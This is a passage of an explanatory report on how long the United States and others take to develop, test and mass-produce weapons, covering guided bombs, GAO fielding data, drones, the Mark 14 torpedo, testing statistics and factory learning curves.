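American forces used barely more guided weapons in 2003 than in 1991. The guided share rose because they used far fewer unguided ones. If the 17,162 guided weapons used in 1991 were 9 per cent of the total, about 174,000 were unguided. Watts finds that the use of unguided weapons then fell by a factor of ten or more. According to widely reported figures, Afghanistan in 2001–02 was the first major American campaign in which most munitions were guided, at roughly 55 to 60 per cent, and the share reached about two thirds in Iraq in 2003. This fits Watts's conclusion that American forces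 by then normally fought campaigns mostly with guided weapons.

### Technology or institutions?

Technological limits explain much of the delay up to 1968. The guided bombs of the 1940s needed an operator who could see the target, and neither lasers nor satellite navigation existed. Many early guided weapons relied on fragile vacuum tubes. The Sparrow air-to-air missile destroyed its target less than 10 per cent of the time in Vietnam, and became reliable only when manufacturers switched to solid-state electronics in the mid-1970s.

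Even after laser guidance worked, it did not suit every weapon. The Army put it into an artillery shell, Copperhead, whose electronics had to survive being fired from a gun. The cost per shell rose by around 550 per cent, the shell entered service 41 months late, and troops fired only about 90 in the Gulf War.

But the Air Force's treatment of Sparrow is also evidence that institutions mattered. The service persisted for years with a missile that usually failed, while it gave much less attention to a bomb that scored a direct hit about half the time. Watts attributes this to whether unguided weapons were a workable alternative. Fighter crews had to make guidance work because an unguided shot had little chance of hitting a distant, maneuvering aircraft. Submariners, who had to hit other submarines deep underwater, adopted guided torpedoes soon after the Second World War for the same reason.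 But a pilot who disliked guided bombs could argue that enough ordinary ones would eventually hit a fixed target such as a bridge.

The US Navy took even longer. Its aircraft carriers had little room to store bombs, and in 1991 it dropped only 632 laser-guided bombs, while the Air Force dropped 8,345. Ten years later, Navy crews missed with about half the laser-guided bombs they aimed at air defences in Afghanistan. The crews had trained little with these bombs, and one of their main laser designator pods was unreliable.

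Guided weapons also need better information about targets. An unguided attack can cover a whole area, but a JDAM goes to a single set of coordinates, and errors in those coordinates are the largest source of its misses. Mobile missile launchers, which fire and then drive away, remained hard to destroy even after bombs had become accurate.

Institutions probably caused more of the delay between 1972 and 1991 than technology did. Vogt was right about European weather, but the services could have used laser-guided bombs on clear days and worked harder on a bomb that worked in bad weather. They tested one with promising results in 1989 but did little more until a war showed why they needed it. The Air Force could not have had JDAM in the 1970s, though, because the satellites were not yet in orbit.

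### Lead times for guided bombs

| Milestone | Laser-guided bomb | JDAM |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | 1958 | Early 1980s |
| Demonstration | By 1965 (laser and detector) | Early 1989 (inertial guidance only) |
| Prototype | 1966 | 1996 |
| Design freeze | No single date | 1997 (approval for first production) |
| First operational unit | 1968 | December 1998 |
| First combat use | May 1968 | 1999 |
| Enough to affect a campaign | 1972 (10,500 in a year) | 2001–02 (6,900 in six months) |
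| **Demonstration to campaign use** | **About 7 years** | **About 13 years** |
| **First combat use to a majority guided share (2001–02)** | **About 33 years** | **About 2½ years** |

Guided weapons took about 58 years from the sinking of the *Roma* to reach a majority share. That share includes every kind of guided weapon, so the last row of the table measures how long the whole force took to change its way of bombing. JDAM's two and a half years look quick largely because the Air Force had decided to rely on guided weapons before JDAM arrived, and could fit the kits to bombs it already had.

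## How long does fielding take now, and which weapons were fielded fastest?

JDAM took nearly ten years from its first successful test to its first operational unit, which is not unusual for an American weapon. New weapon systems take an average of 12 years to reach service members, according to *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (3 December 2026) by GAO, Congress's auditor. A few weapons have arrived much faster. In 1991 the US Air Force got a new bomb into combat in less than four weeks, but dropped only two. The fastest programmes to produce a new weapon by the million took about two to three and a half years.

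### What the 12 years measure

The figure comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, including 75 that count as major. A programme generally qualifies as major if the Pentagon expects to spend more than $1 billion developing the weapon or more than $4.5 billion buying it. Like Tate, GAO counts from a programme's formal start to initial operational capability, so the 12 years leave out earlier research.

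By the time of the review, 43 of the 75 major programmes had reached initial capability, after an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 expected to take an average of 149 months, a little over 12 years. The other 15 had either not reported a date or kept it secret. The 12-year average thus appears to be a forecast for unfinished programmes, not the time finished ones took. GAO thinks it will probably rise, because six programmes have yet to set new dates and others have postponed tests and reviews without changing the delivery dates that depend on them.

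The 12 years in the assessment are the whole time from start to first capability, so the Military Times headline *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (Peck, 2026) is wrong. GAO reports delays separately. Over the past year, two programmes officially delayed their initial capability by more than 12 months, and eight more postponed tests or decisions that must come before it.

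The average is also a poor guide to ordinary weapons, because the major programmes include aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and satellites. It is higher than the median of roughly eight years that Tate found for major programmes since the late 1980s, but that alone does not show that fielding has slowed, because a few very long programmes raise an average much more than a median.

GAO blames slow fielding mainly on the Pentagon's practice of fixing a weapon's requirements years in advance, then designing, testing and building it in sequence. Programme officials pointed to immature technology, faulty software and poor test results. A new control system for GPS satellites had taken 13 years and more than $7 billion by late 2025, when the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling it.

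The Pentagon already has a faster route, which is meant to take no more than five years. But of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with technology not yet shown to work in realistic conditions. Among those 18, most of the programmes still on the route have yet to show that theirs works. The F-15EX fighter, an updated version of an old design, started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. GAO's only recommendation in July was that rapid programmes should start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

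### The reforms of 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to overhaul how it buys weapons. That November the Pentagon published a strategy for what it now calls the Warfighting Acquisition System. It plans to manage related weapons as a portfolio instead of running each programme on its own. It also wants modular designs with parts it can replace separately, and testing that varies with the size of the programme. It had already cut the staff of its independent testing office. Congress added reforms in the defence act for 2026, which puts more emphasis on buying commercial products and trying out weapons with the people who will use them.

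GAO supports the aims but doubts that the services will carry them out. It found that earlier reforms with the same purpose had not changed the Pentagon's slow, step-by-step development. For its December report, GAO compared each service's plans with how leading companies develop products. The plans did not fully commit the services to building weapons in short cycles of design and testing, or let portfolio managers trade one need against another. GAO attributed this partly to reluctance to give the managers that much power and partly to the difficulty of coordinating requirements, budgets and purchasing, which the services have long handled separately.

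It is too early to judge the reforms by their results, because a major programme that started in 2026 and took the average time would deliver its first capability in 2038.

### The proximity fuze

Anti-aircraft shells rarely hit an aircraft directly. Early in the Second World War, gunners set a timer in each shell's fuze so that the shell would burst at the distance where they expected the target to be. A proximity fuze is a small radio in the nose of the shell that transmits radio waves and sets off the shell when the reflection from a target becomes strong enough.

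British researchers devised a suitable circuit in 1940, and an American team under the physicist Merle Tuve began work that August. The team's hardest task was to make vacuum tubes and a battery that could survive being fired from a gun, which subjected them to up to 20,000 times the force of gravity.

In January 1942 the team fired a batch of shells with fuzes from a pilot production line, and 52 per cent of the fuzes worked. The US Navy thought this was good enough to start production. In January 1943 the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese aircraft with the new shells, two years and five months after the American work began.

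American factories had delivered almost two million proximity fuzes by the end of 1943, and a year later they were making about 40,000 a day. The cost of each fuze fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945. By the Navy's count, about a quarter of the 5-inch anti-aircraft shells it fired in 1943 had proximity fuzes, and these shells accounted for 51 per cent of the hits on enemy aircraft. So the fuze was fielded at scale within about three and a half years of the start of work on it. Allied commanders did not let ground artillery use it in Europe until December 1944, because they feared that the Germans would recover an unexploded shell and copy it.

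### Twenty-six days in 1991

When the Gulf War began, the Air Force had no bomb that could reach Iraq's deepest command bunkers. It asked industry for ideas, and on 1 February 1991 workers at an Army arsenal in New York State began turning surplus howitzer barrels into cases for a new bomb, the GBU-28. The barrels were long, heavy and made of very strong steel, so they could go deep into the ground without breaking up. Laboratory staff in Florida stood the first cases upright in the ground and filled them with explosive by hand. Engineers adapted an existing laser-guidance kit to fit the bomb.

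The Air Force first tested the bomb in flight on 20 February. Six days later, testers fired one from a rocket sled and it went through more than 20 feet of concrete. The first two bombs for combat reached Saudi Arabia on 27 February, and F-111 crews dropped both on a bunker near Baghdad that night, hours before the ceasefire began. One missed and the other hit.

### Ukraine's small attack drones

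The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears goggles that show the drone's camera view, and flies the drone and its explosive charge into the target. Ukrainian volunteers began turning racing drones into weapons in 2022. According to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), FPV drones appeared on the battlefield in 2023 in response to a shortage of artillery shells, and more than 160 Ukrainian companies now make them.

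Published figures for Ukrainian drones measure different things:

- **All military drones made:** 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*.
- **FPV drones that the armed forces received:** 3 million in 2025, almost two and a half times as many as the year before, according to the defence minister, whom Hubina (2025) quotes in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*. This implies about 1.2 million in 2024.
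- **FPV drones that industry could make:** more than 8 million a year as of January 2026, according to the security council.

In July 2026 President Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and planned to reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The 10 million may be closer to capacity than to output. In June 2025, according to the defence publisher Janes, Zelensky said Ukraine could make about eight million drones a year but could not afford to. The figure for output that year is at least 4 million, which may be as little as half of that capacity.

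Funding has since increased. In October 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025, and had ordered 5.5 times as many. Powers (2026) reports this under the headline *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, but the figures cover one agency's purchases rather than total production, and 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270 per cent.

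On any of these measures, Ukraine had fielded small attack drones at scale by 2024, about two years after volunteers improvised the first ones. Ukraine's security council attributes 60 per cent of Russian losses to FPV drones. This figure may be inflated, since it is a wartime government's claim about its own weapon, but even half that share would be enough to affect a campaign.

Larger drones are harder to make in such numbers. Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026), compared with more than 27,000 drones of all kinds a day, based on Zelensky's figure.

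### Replicator and the newest American drones

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the Pentagon's second most senior official, announced the Replicator initiative. It aimed to field several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous drones within two years, for use in the air, at sea and elsewhere. The first part cost about $1 billion.

*Move Fast and Scale* is an insiders' account of what followed, written by Hicks and Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter. The Pentagon usually takes one to two years to confirm what commanders need and choose weapons to meet that need. Replicator's staff had done both by December 2023, because they got the various offices to reach agreement during a call instead of passing a memo from one to the next. The first drones reached troops in May 2024, nine months after the announcement.

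Deliveries then fell short. The exact number is secret, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that the initiative seemed to have fielded hundreds of drones, not thousands, by the August 2025 deadline. Responsible Statecraft attributes the same finding to the Congressional Research Service. DefenseScoop (2025) quotes a former director of the programme as saying that his team had helped supply "hundreds of drones to warfighters" by the summer of 2025 and had thousands more on contract.

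Hicks and Sherman say they do not know whether Replicator met its deadline, since they left office that January. They emphasise budget problems. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. Technical glitches and difficulty getting the systems to work together also contributed. Hicks and Sherman have an interest in presenting the initiative as a success, but their account of the approvals is specific and plausible. Replicator saved about a year at the start and still missed its target, so slow approval can't have been the only obstacle.

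Newer American drones have arrived faster, though still in modest numbers. The Pentagon first showed LUCAS, a one-way attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed, in July 2025. A squadron in the Middle East had it by 23 November. Those four months leave out earlier work, because the manufacturer had already built a similar drone for target practice.

In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems to its Middle East command that year, for about $782 million. More than 24,000 were counter-drone systems, and just over 1,300 were one-way attack drones (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, 2026).

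The Pentagon buys small FPV drones from the winners of contests it runs under a programme called Drone Dominance. The first contest ended in March 2026. By June the Pentagon had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones to the services, according to *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026). A parts shortage then slowed the winners' deliveries, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). Makers of artillery shells and missile interceptors have had similar trouble increasing output.

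The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second contest, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). Ukraine's forces received about that many FPV drones every week in 2025.

### What the fast cases have in common

| Weapon | Start | First use or delivery | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity fuze | August 1940 | January 1943 (2 years 5 months) | Almost 2 million by the end of 1943 |
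| GBU-28 | February 1991 | February 1991 (26 days) | 2 used in the war |
| Ukrainian FPV drones | 2022 | 2022–23 | About 1.2 million in 2024 |
| Replicator | August 2023 | May 2024 (9 months) | Hundreds by mid-2025 |
| LUCAS | July 2025 (first public display) | November 2025 (4 months) | One squadron |

A weapon that reaches combat quickly may not be quick to produce in large numbers. The GBU-28's makers did not need a production line because they could machine and fill each bomb by hand. That method would not have worked for thousands of bombs, and the supply of spare howitzer barrels used for the casings was limited. The proximity fuze took far longer to reach combat, but by then several companies were ready to make it in quantity.

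Most of the fast weapons used parts that already existed. The GBU-28 consisted of a gun barrel, explosive and a modified guidance kit, and the first FPV drones used the motors, cameras and radios of racing drones. The proximity fuze is a partial exception. Its tubes had to be far tougher than any on sale, but American industry already made radios by the million, and General Electric made some of the tubes in a plant that had produced Christmas-tree lights.

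The new weapons also fitted into existing forces. The Navy already had the guns and gunners to fire shells with the new fuze, and F-111 crews had been using laser-guided bombs for weeks when the GBU-28 arrived. By contrast, the Luftwaffe had to retrain its pilots and mechanics for the Me 262, and the RAF had to create a reporting system for radar. FPV drones needed new pilots and units, but a few soldiers could start using them without waiting for the rest of the army.

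Each item was fairly simple, and its users could tolerate failures. The Navy accepted a fuze that worked about half the time because a dud wasted only one shell, and the Air Force sent the GBU-28 into combat the day after its sled test. Many FPV drones miss or lose their signal to jamming, but the pilot is not on board and can send another. No air force could accept such a failure rate in a crewed aircraft.

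Feedback from combat mattered most in Ukraine. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026), troops film every hit on a Russian drone, and officials verify the videos and use them to decide which methods to expand. Troops logged 1.8 million mission results in September 2026. The GBU-28, however, reached combat without such feedback. Feedback seems to help more with improving a weapon and choosing which version to mass-produce than with getting the first one into use.

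These features make fast fielding possible but do not guarantee it. Replicator focused on simple, expendable drones, several already in development, and still fell short of its goal.

### Is the delay just bureaucracy?

One objection to the 12-year average is that it measures time spent on paperwork rather than the time weapons need. Acquisition Talk's blog post *How today’s DoD tech is either incremental change to legacy or adopted* blames slow fielding on the budgeting system that Robert McNamara introduced as defence secretary in the 1960s. Officials must predict a weapon's cost, schedule and performance before its programme starts, which favours small changes to existing weapons over new ideas. The post cites the V-22 tiltrotor aircraft and the F-22 fighter, which each took about 25 years to reach initial capability.

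Replicator's staff cut a year or more from the approvals. In 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates made armoured trucks that could withstand roadside bombs the Pentagon's top priority, against the advice of his senior officials, and the Pentagon later deployed tens of thousands of them. It kept the requirements to a minimum, and produced, tested and fielded the trucks at the same time. But the trucks relied on proven technology, and a former manager of the programme wrote that most programmes could not copy its "almost unlimited budget".

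The budgeting system cannot explain everything, though. The Air Force started the laser-guided bomb programme in 1965, several years after McNamara introduced the system, and was using the bomb in combat by 1968. The post wrongly lists the bomb among the weapons that came before the system.

The programmes of the Second World War offer a better test, because their governments badly wanted results and set aside many peacetime rules. Weapons that depended on new technology still took years. Measured from the first demonstration of each technology, Britain's radar chain took four and a half years (mostly in peacetime), its first jet squadron over seven, and the atomic bomb almost three. The American B-29 bomber took almost four and a half years from the Army's specification in January 1940 to its first combat mission in June 1944, and its engines still tended to catch fire. Engineers on these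 projects lost much of their time to physical faults, which no change in the rules would have removed.

A rough guess from these cases is that a government in an emergency could field a complex new weapon in perhaps half the present 11 or 12 years, but probably not in one or two. Modern weapons contain far more electronics and software than a B-29, so the wartime figures may make today's programmes look more wasteful than they are.

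Some of the time saved in wartime also came from taking risks that can backfire. The US Navy recently cut a planned class of 20 frigates to two after years of design changes. GAO had advised the Navy to consider finishing the design before starting to build the second ship. The Manhattan Project took a similar risk with a plant at Oak Ridge, but it could pay for the repairs that followed, and it had other plants under way in case that one failed.

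## Why can testing not simply be hurried?

A government can shorten testing by building more test weapons and running different tests at the same time. It can save much less time on faults that appear only after long use, or only once engineers have fixed an earlier fault. Skipping tests can cause a longer delay than doing them would have. The US Navy went to war in 1941 with a torpedo that it had never properly tested with a live warhead, and took almost 22 months to find and fix the three main faults.

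### What tests are for

Some tests only confirm what engineers expect, such as a missile's range. Others look for faults that no one predicted. Nobody can schedule that work accurately, because engineers have to notice each fault, explain it and fix it, and the fix may cause another.

Testers also need to know how often a weapon works. One hit proves that a missile can reach its target, but not that nine out of ten will.

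Weapons may also behave differently in real weather, with ordinary crews and against an enemy who reacts. Damp and poorly trained operators hampered early radar sets, and the Allies were soon ready to jam Germany's guided bombs.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose that a missile works with probability R each time. The chance that n missiles in a row all work is R^n. To be confident at level C that the reliability is at least R, testers need a run of successes so long that a less reliable missile would rarely achieve it. This means that R^n must be no more than 1 − C, so with no failures:

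n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

| Reliability to show | Confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |

If the testers allow one failure, they need 38 trials instead of 22. A missile that is 90 per cent reliable would get through 22 trials without a failure only about one time in ten. To have an 80 per cent chance of doing so, a missile would need to be about 99 per cent reliable.

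Trials on this scale are affordable for a cheap fuze, but 299 Tomahawk cruise missiles at nearly $2 million each would cost almost $600 million. Testers of expensive weapons can usually afford far fewer. A US Navy missile for attacking radars succeeded in only one of three tests in fiscal 2025, according to FlightGlobal, and the Pentagon's testers do not expect full operational tests until after the missile reaches initial operational capability. Even if all three tests had succeeded, the testers could have been 90 per cent confident only that the missile worked at least 46 per cent of the time.

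The formula holds only if the trials are independent, the weapons are all alike and the conditions match those of war. Twenty-two firings in calm weather give little evidence of how a weapon will perform in storms, and testers who wanted the same assurance for each of four kinds of weather would need 88. If engineers change the design after 15 firings, those results may no longer count.

### How reliability improves

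During development the design keeps changing, so testers need a different calculation. In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, published a pattern that he had found in several kinds of machinery. As engineers tested a machine and fixed its faults, the average time between failures rose with total test time:

time between failures = k × (total test time)^a

Here k depends on the machine, and a measures how quickly it improves. Making the machine run ten times as long between failures takes 10^(1/a) times as much testing, or about 316 times as much if a is 0.4. Progress slows because the most common faults show up first, while rare ones may take thousands of hours to appear.

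For example, suppose a machine runs for ten hours between failures after 100 hours of testing. To reach 100 hours between failures, it would need about 31,600 hours of testing, or 3.6 years running day and night.

Duane's pattern summarizes experience, and it holds only while engineers work steadily to find and fix the causes of failures. Running a machine for longer without fixing anything does not make it more reliable. Better diagnosis can save a lot of time by raising a. An increase from 0.4 to 0.5 cuts the testing needed for a tenfold gain in reliability from 316 times the initial amount to 100 times.

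### What parallel testing can save

Twenty machines running at once could complete the 31,600 hours in a little over nine weeks, and a government at war would probably pay for them. But engineers would still need time to understand each failure and change the design. The machines would also share any design faults, so they may all fail in the same way and have to wait for the same repair.

Testing more copies at once does not speed up wear. Running a hundred Jumo 004 jet engines for an hour each would not have shown which blades stretched too far after 25 hours. Engineers can sometimes run parts hotter or faster to wear them out sooner, but then they have to show that the parts fail as they would in normal use.

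Test ranges can also limit how many tests run at once. The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, says that American weapons and the threats they face have outgrown the airspace at the open-air ranges.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's main submarine torpedo when the country entered World War II in December 1941. Its designers intended a magnetic sensor to set off the warhead as the torpedo passed under a ship, where the blast would do the most damage. If the torpedo hit the hull instead, a firing pin was meant to set off the warhead.

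Each torpedo cost about $10,000, and the Navy was reluctant to destroy any in tests. In practice runs, crews used dummy warheads so that they could recover the torpedo. In 1926, the Navy tested an early magnetic exploder by firing two torpedoes at an old submarine, and one passed underneath without exploding.

The first fault was that the Mark 14 ran about ten feet too deep, partly because a live warhead weighed more than a dummy one. The depth sensor was also in a place where water rushing past gave a false reading. The recorder testers used to check depth had a similar error, so the practice runs had looked correct. When captains reported torpedoes passing harmlessly under ships, the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance tended to blame their aim. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Western Australia, and the holes showed how deep the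 torpedoes were running. The bureau accepted the fault that August.

Correcting the depth exposed the second fault. More torpedoes now ran at the right depth for the magnetic sensor, but many exploded before they reached the ship. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to switch the sensor off.

Crews then had to rely on the firing pin, which was also faulty. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired at a stopped Japanese tanker from an ideal angle, and torpedo after torpedo hit without exploding. Crews in Hawaii fired torpedoes at an underwater cliff and dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates from a crane. When the warheads landed squarely, about seven in ten failed, because the impact jammed the pin before it reached the detonator. Glancing hits worked better, so well-aimed torpedoes were more likely to fail.

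Workshops at Pearl Harbor made lighter firing pins, and submarines began taking them on patrol at the end of September. No one could have learned much about the pin from torpedoes that passed under their targets or exploded early.

If seven in ten torpedoes failed, three live shots fired squarely at a steel target would have had a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one dud. The Navy could have found this fault before the war for the price of a few torpedoes. Once it had proof, it fixed the pin in about two months. Much of the rest of the 22 months was spent convincing officials that the torpedo was to blame.

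### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The office oversees the services' tests and reports to Congress on whether weapons work.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the 126 were filled. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

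GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit published in June, found that the remaining staff had to cover more programmes, some of them outside their expertise, and lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. It also reported that the number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, and that staffing had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's faster route as of February.

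The office's staff told GAO that the cuts had made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They had an interest in saying so, and GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed, though such faults are harder to find with fewer people checking. The office no longer oversees the Army's new rifle, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by a group that campaigns for government oversight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* says the office has also stopped overseeing the GBU-57, a very large bomb the Air Force used against Iran in 2025. The services can still test these weapons themselves, but Congress and the public lose an independent judgement of the results.

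The office had also taken its unclassified annual reports off its public website by 31 July 2026, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Critics saw the removal as another attempt to avoid scrutiny. In mid-August, POGO found that the files were still online but unlinked, and published its own links.

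Hegseth has defended the wider reforms by arguing that delay is dangerous too. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. This is reasonable, because troops who wait years for a better weapon have to fight with a worse one. But commanders can judge that trade-off only if they know how well the new weapon works, and the cuts make this harder to find out.

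### The T-7A trainer

Boeing and its Swedish partner Saab used detailed digital models to design the T-7A Red Hawk, a jet for training US Air Force pilots. The first prototype flew in December 2016, about three years after design work began, and Boeing won the contract in September 2018.

The T-7A was still not in service in late 2026. The Air Force had once scheduled initial operational capability for March 2026, but moved it to January 2027 and then to early 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Expected IOC for T-7A Not Until Second Quarter of FY 2028*. The latest forecast, which Seck (2026) reported in November in *Too easy to fly?*, is that the jet could enter service as soon as 2027, which would still be at least ten years after the prototype's first flight.

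DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)* says developmental testing of the T-7A will run until the last three months of 2027. The Air Force first planned to decide on full-rate production by September 2025, but the decision has slipped to January 2029, according to MiGFlug's *T-7A Full-Rate Production Slips to 2029* (2026), which cites GAO.

The T-7A's ejection system caused much of the trouble. The original did not meet the Air Force's minimum safety requirements. Engineers test ejection seats by firing them from a sled on rails, and a medium-speed test in February 2024 showed that the timing had improved. In a faster test in June, the seat's timing was right, but a hose interfered with a switch, which could have caused the wrong kind of ejection, and the redesigned canopy did not break as planned, according to TWZ's *New details about T-7A Red Hawk jet trainer ejection system woes emerge*.

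DOT&E also lists problems with flight-control software, vibration and flying with the nose at a steep angle. A year earlier, it had reported that the first tests in a chamber that simulates hot and cold weather revealed several faults and led to a second round more than a year later.

The early T-7A prototypes have been less useful for testing than their quick first flights suggested. Boeing flew two of them for 548.5 hours in fiscal 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More Test T-7 Aircraft Could Help Air Force Make Up for Data*. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, will not use the results in its final evaluation because the prototypes differ too much from the later aircraft. The Air Force is buying four more test aircraft, for a total of nine, to speed up testing. In June 2026 developmental and operational testers flew together for the first time, according to AVweb's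 *T-7A Completes First Joint Test Sortie*, so some of the remaining tests can overlap.

Digital design may still have helped, since no one knows how long the T-7A would have taken with older methods. But most of the visible time savings came before the first flight, and the delays came after it. Air Force officials also had trouble getting the aircraft's digital data in time, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

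### Could better models replace most live tests?

The T-7A is only one programme, and the best evidence for simulation comes from the F-35 fighter. To test the F-35, the Pentagon built a simulator in which pilots faced many enemy defences at once. DOT&E says testers could not have staged these scenarios in the open air, so the simulator made the tests better as well as cheaper to repeat.

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and instead certifies its arsenal using computer models, laboratory experiments and inspections of ageing parts.

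Models can also reduce the number of live trials. Suppose earlier comparisons justify counting a simulation as 12 successful firings. Testers would then need ten live firings instead of 22 to show 90 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence. They could use the model to choose the ten conditions most likely to cause a failure.

The Pentagon has hardly begun to use these methods. Of 48 programmes that GAO reviewed in July 2026, only four were testing or planning to test a complete digital prototype in a digital version of its operating environment. Four, including some of the same programmes, had or planned a full digital twin, a model that updates automatically with data from the real weapon. Programme officials said that such models need a large early investment, skilled staff and time to check their accuracy. The disappointing record of today's programmes is therefore weak evidence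 of what much better models could do.

The main objection to replacing live tests with computer models is that engineers have to check a model against reality before they can rely on it. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) accepts that live tests cannot cover every combat scenario, but says testers must continually compare their models' predictions with physical results. This checking can itself cause delay. The Pentagon had planned to decide on full-rate production of the F-35 in 2019, but did not do so until March 2024, largely because the simulator was not ready. Nuclear scientists can trust their models partly because they have data from more than a thousand earlier American test explosions.

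A model can also contain the same mistake as the weapon. The Mark 14's depth recorder had much the same error as the depth control it was supposed to check, so the two agreed even though both were wrong. A simulation of the T-7A's ejection seat would have predicted the hose problem only if someone had modelled how the hose moved at high speed.

Models should therefore save the most time on weapons that closely resemble ones engineers have already tested, such as a new guidance kit for an old bomb. They should save less time at first on a weapon that depends on a new physical effect, because engineers have few test results to check the models against. Programmes that have invested heavily in digital design still plan live tests. The Army, for example, received two virtual prototypes of its new assault aircraft in July 2025 and plans to fly a physical one in early 2028.

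## What limits production once a design works?

A weapon that has passed its tests can still take years to reach troops in useful numbers, because someone has to build and equip a factory, then find enough parts and workers to run it. Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan took three years to reach peak output of the B-24 bomber, which was already flying when Ford broke ground. The US Army has used 155-millimetre artillery shells for about a century, but in March 2026, more than three years after it set out to increase production, it was making little more than a third of its target.

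### From drawings to deliveries

Once a design is final, engineers have to work out how to make each part in quantity. Prototype builders can file a part until it fits, but a production line needs thousands of parts that fit without adjustment. Toolmakers therefore make dies to press metal into shape and jigs to hold parts in position. Many of these tools suit only one product.

A factory needs a building, a power supply and machine tools, such as lathes and presses. Its managers have to choose suppliers and order scarce materials long before final assembly. Before the factory can start raising output, it has to prove that its first products meet the specification. The US Army calls this a first article test.

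Much of this work can overlap, but it is still slow. Sophisticated American missiles take 25 to 51 months to manufacture, according to *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research centre. Even missiles that companies have made for years take this long.

Labour and quality control can cause further delay. DefenseScoop (2026) reported GAO findings on the hypersonic missile that Lockheed Martin makes for the Army and Navy. In March 2025 each missile took far more labour to assemble than the planned production rate allowed, and inspectors also found that the company had used contaminated material in the heat-resistant coating. The Army has waited even longer for a new tank shell. *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026) reported in December that the contractor had delivered only 1.5 per cent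 of the rounds scheduled between 2021 and 2026.

### Why the slowest supplier sets the rate

A factory can't finish more weapons than its scarcest part allows. Suppose each missile needs one motor and one seeker, the device that finds the target. If suppliers can deliver 100 motors and 300 seekers a month, the factory can complete 100 missiles a month. Extra seekers would pile up unused, as Me 262 airframes did in 1944 for lack of engines. Extra motors would raise output until it reached 300 missiles a month, the limit set by the supply of seekers.

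Production is more likely to be delayed when a weapon's parts come from many suppliers. If there are ten suppliers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of delivering on time in a given month, all ten will deliver on time in only about 35 per cent of months. A stock of spare parts helps, but a factory that is trying to increase output soon uses it up.

### The learning curve

Factories usually need less labour per unit as they gain experience. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright published a rule for aircraft: each time the total number built doubled, the labour needed for the next one fell by 20 per cent, according to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021). This regular fall is called a learning curve. As a formula:

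labour for unit n = labour for the first unit × n^b, where b = log₂(0.8) ≈ −0.322

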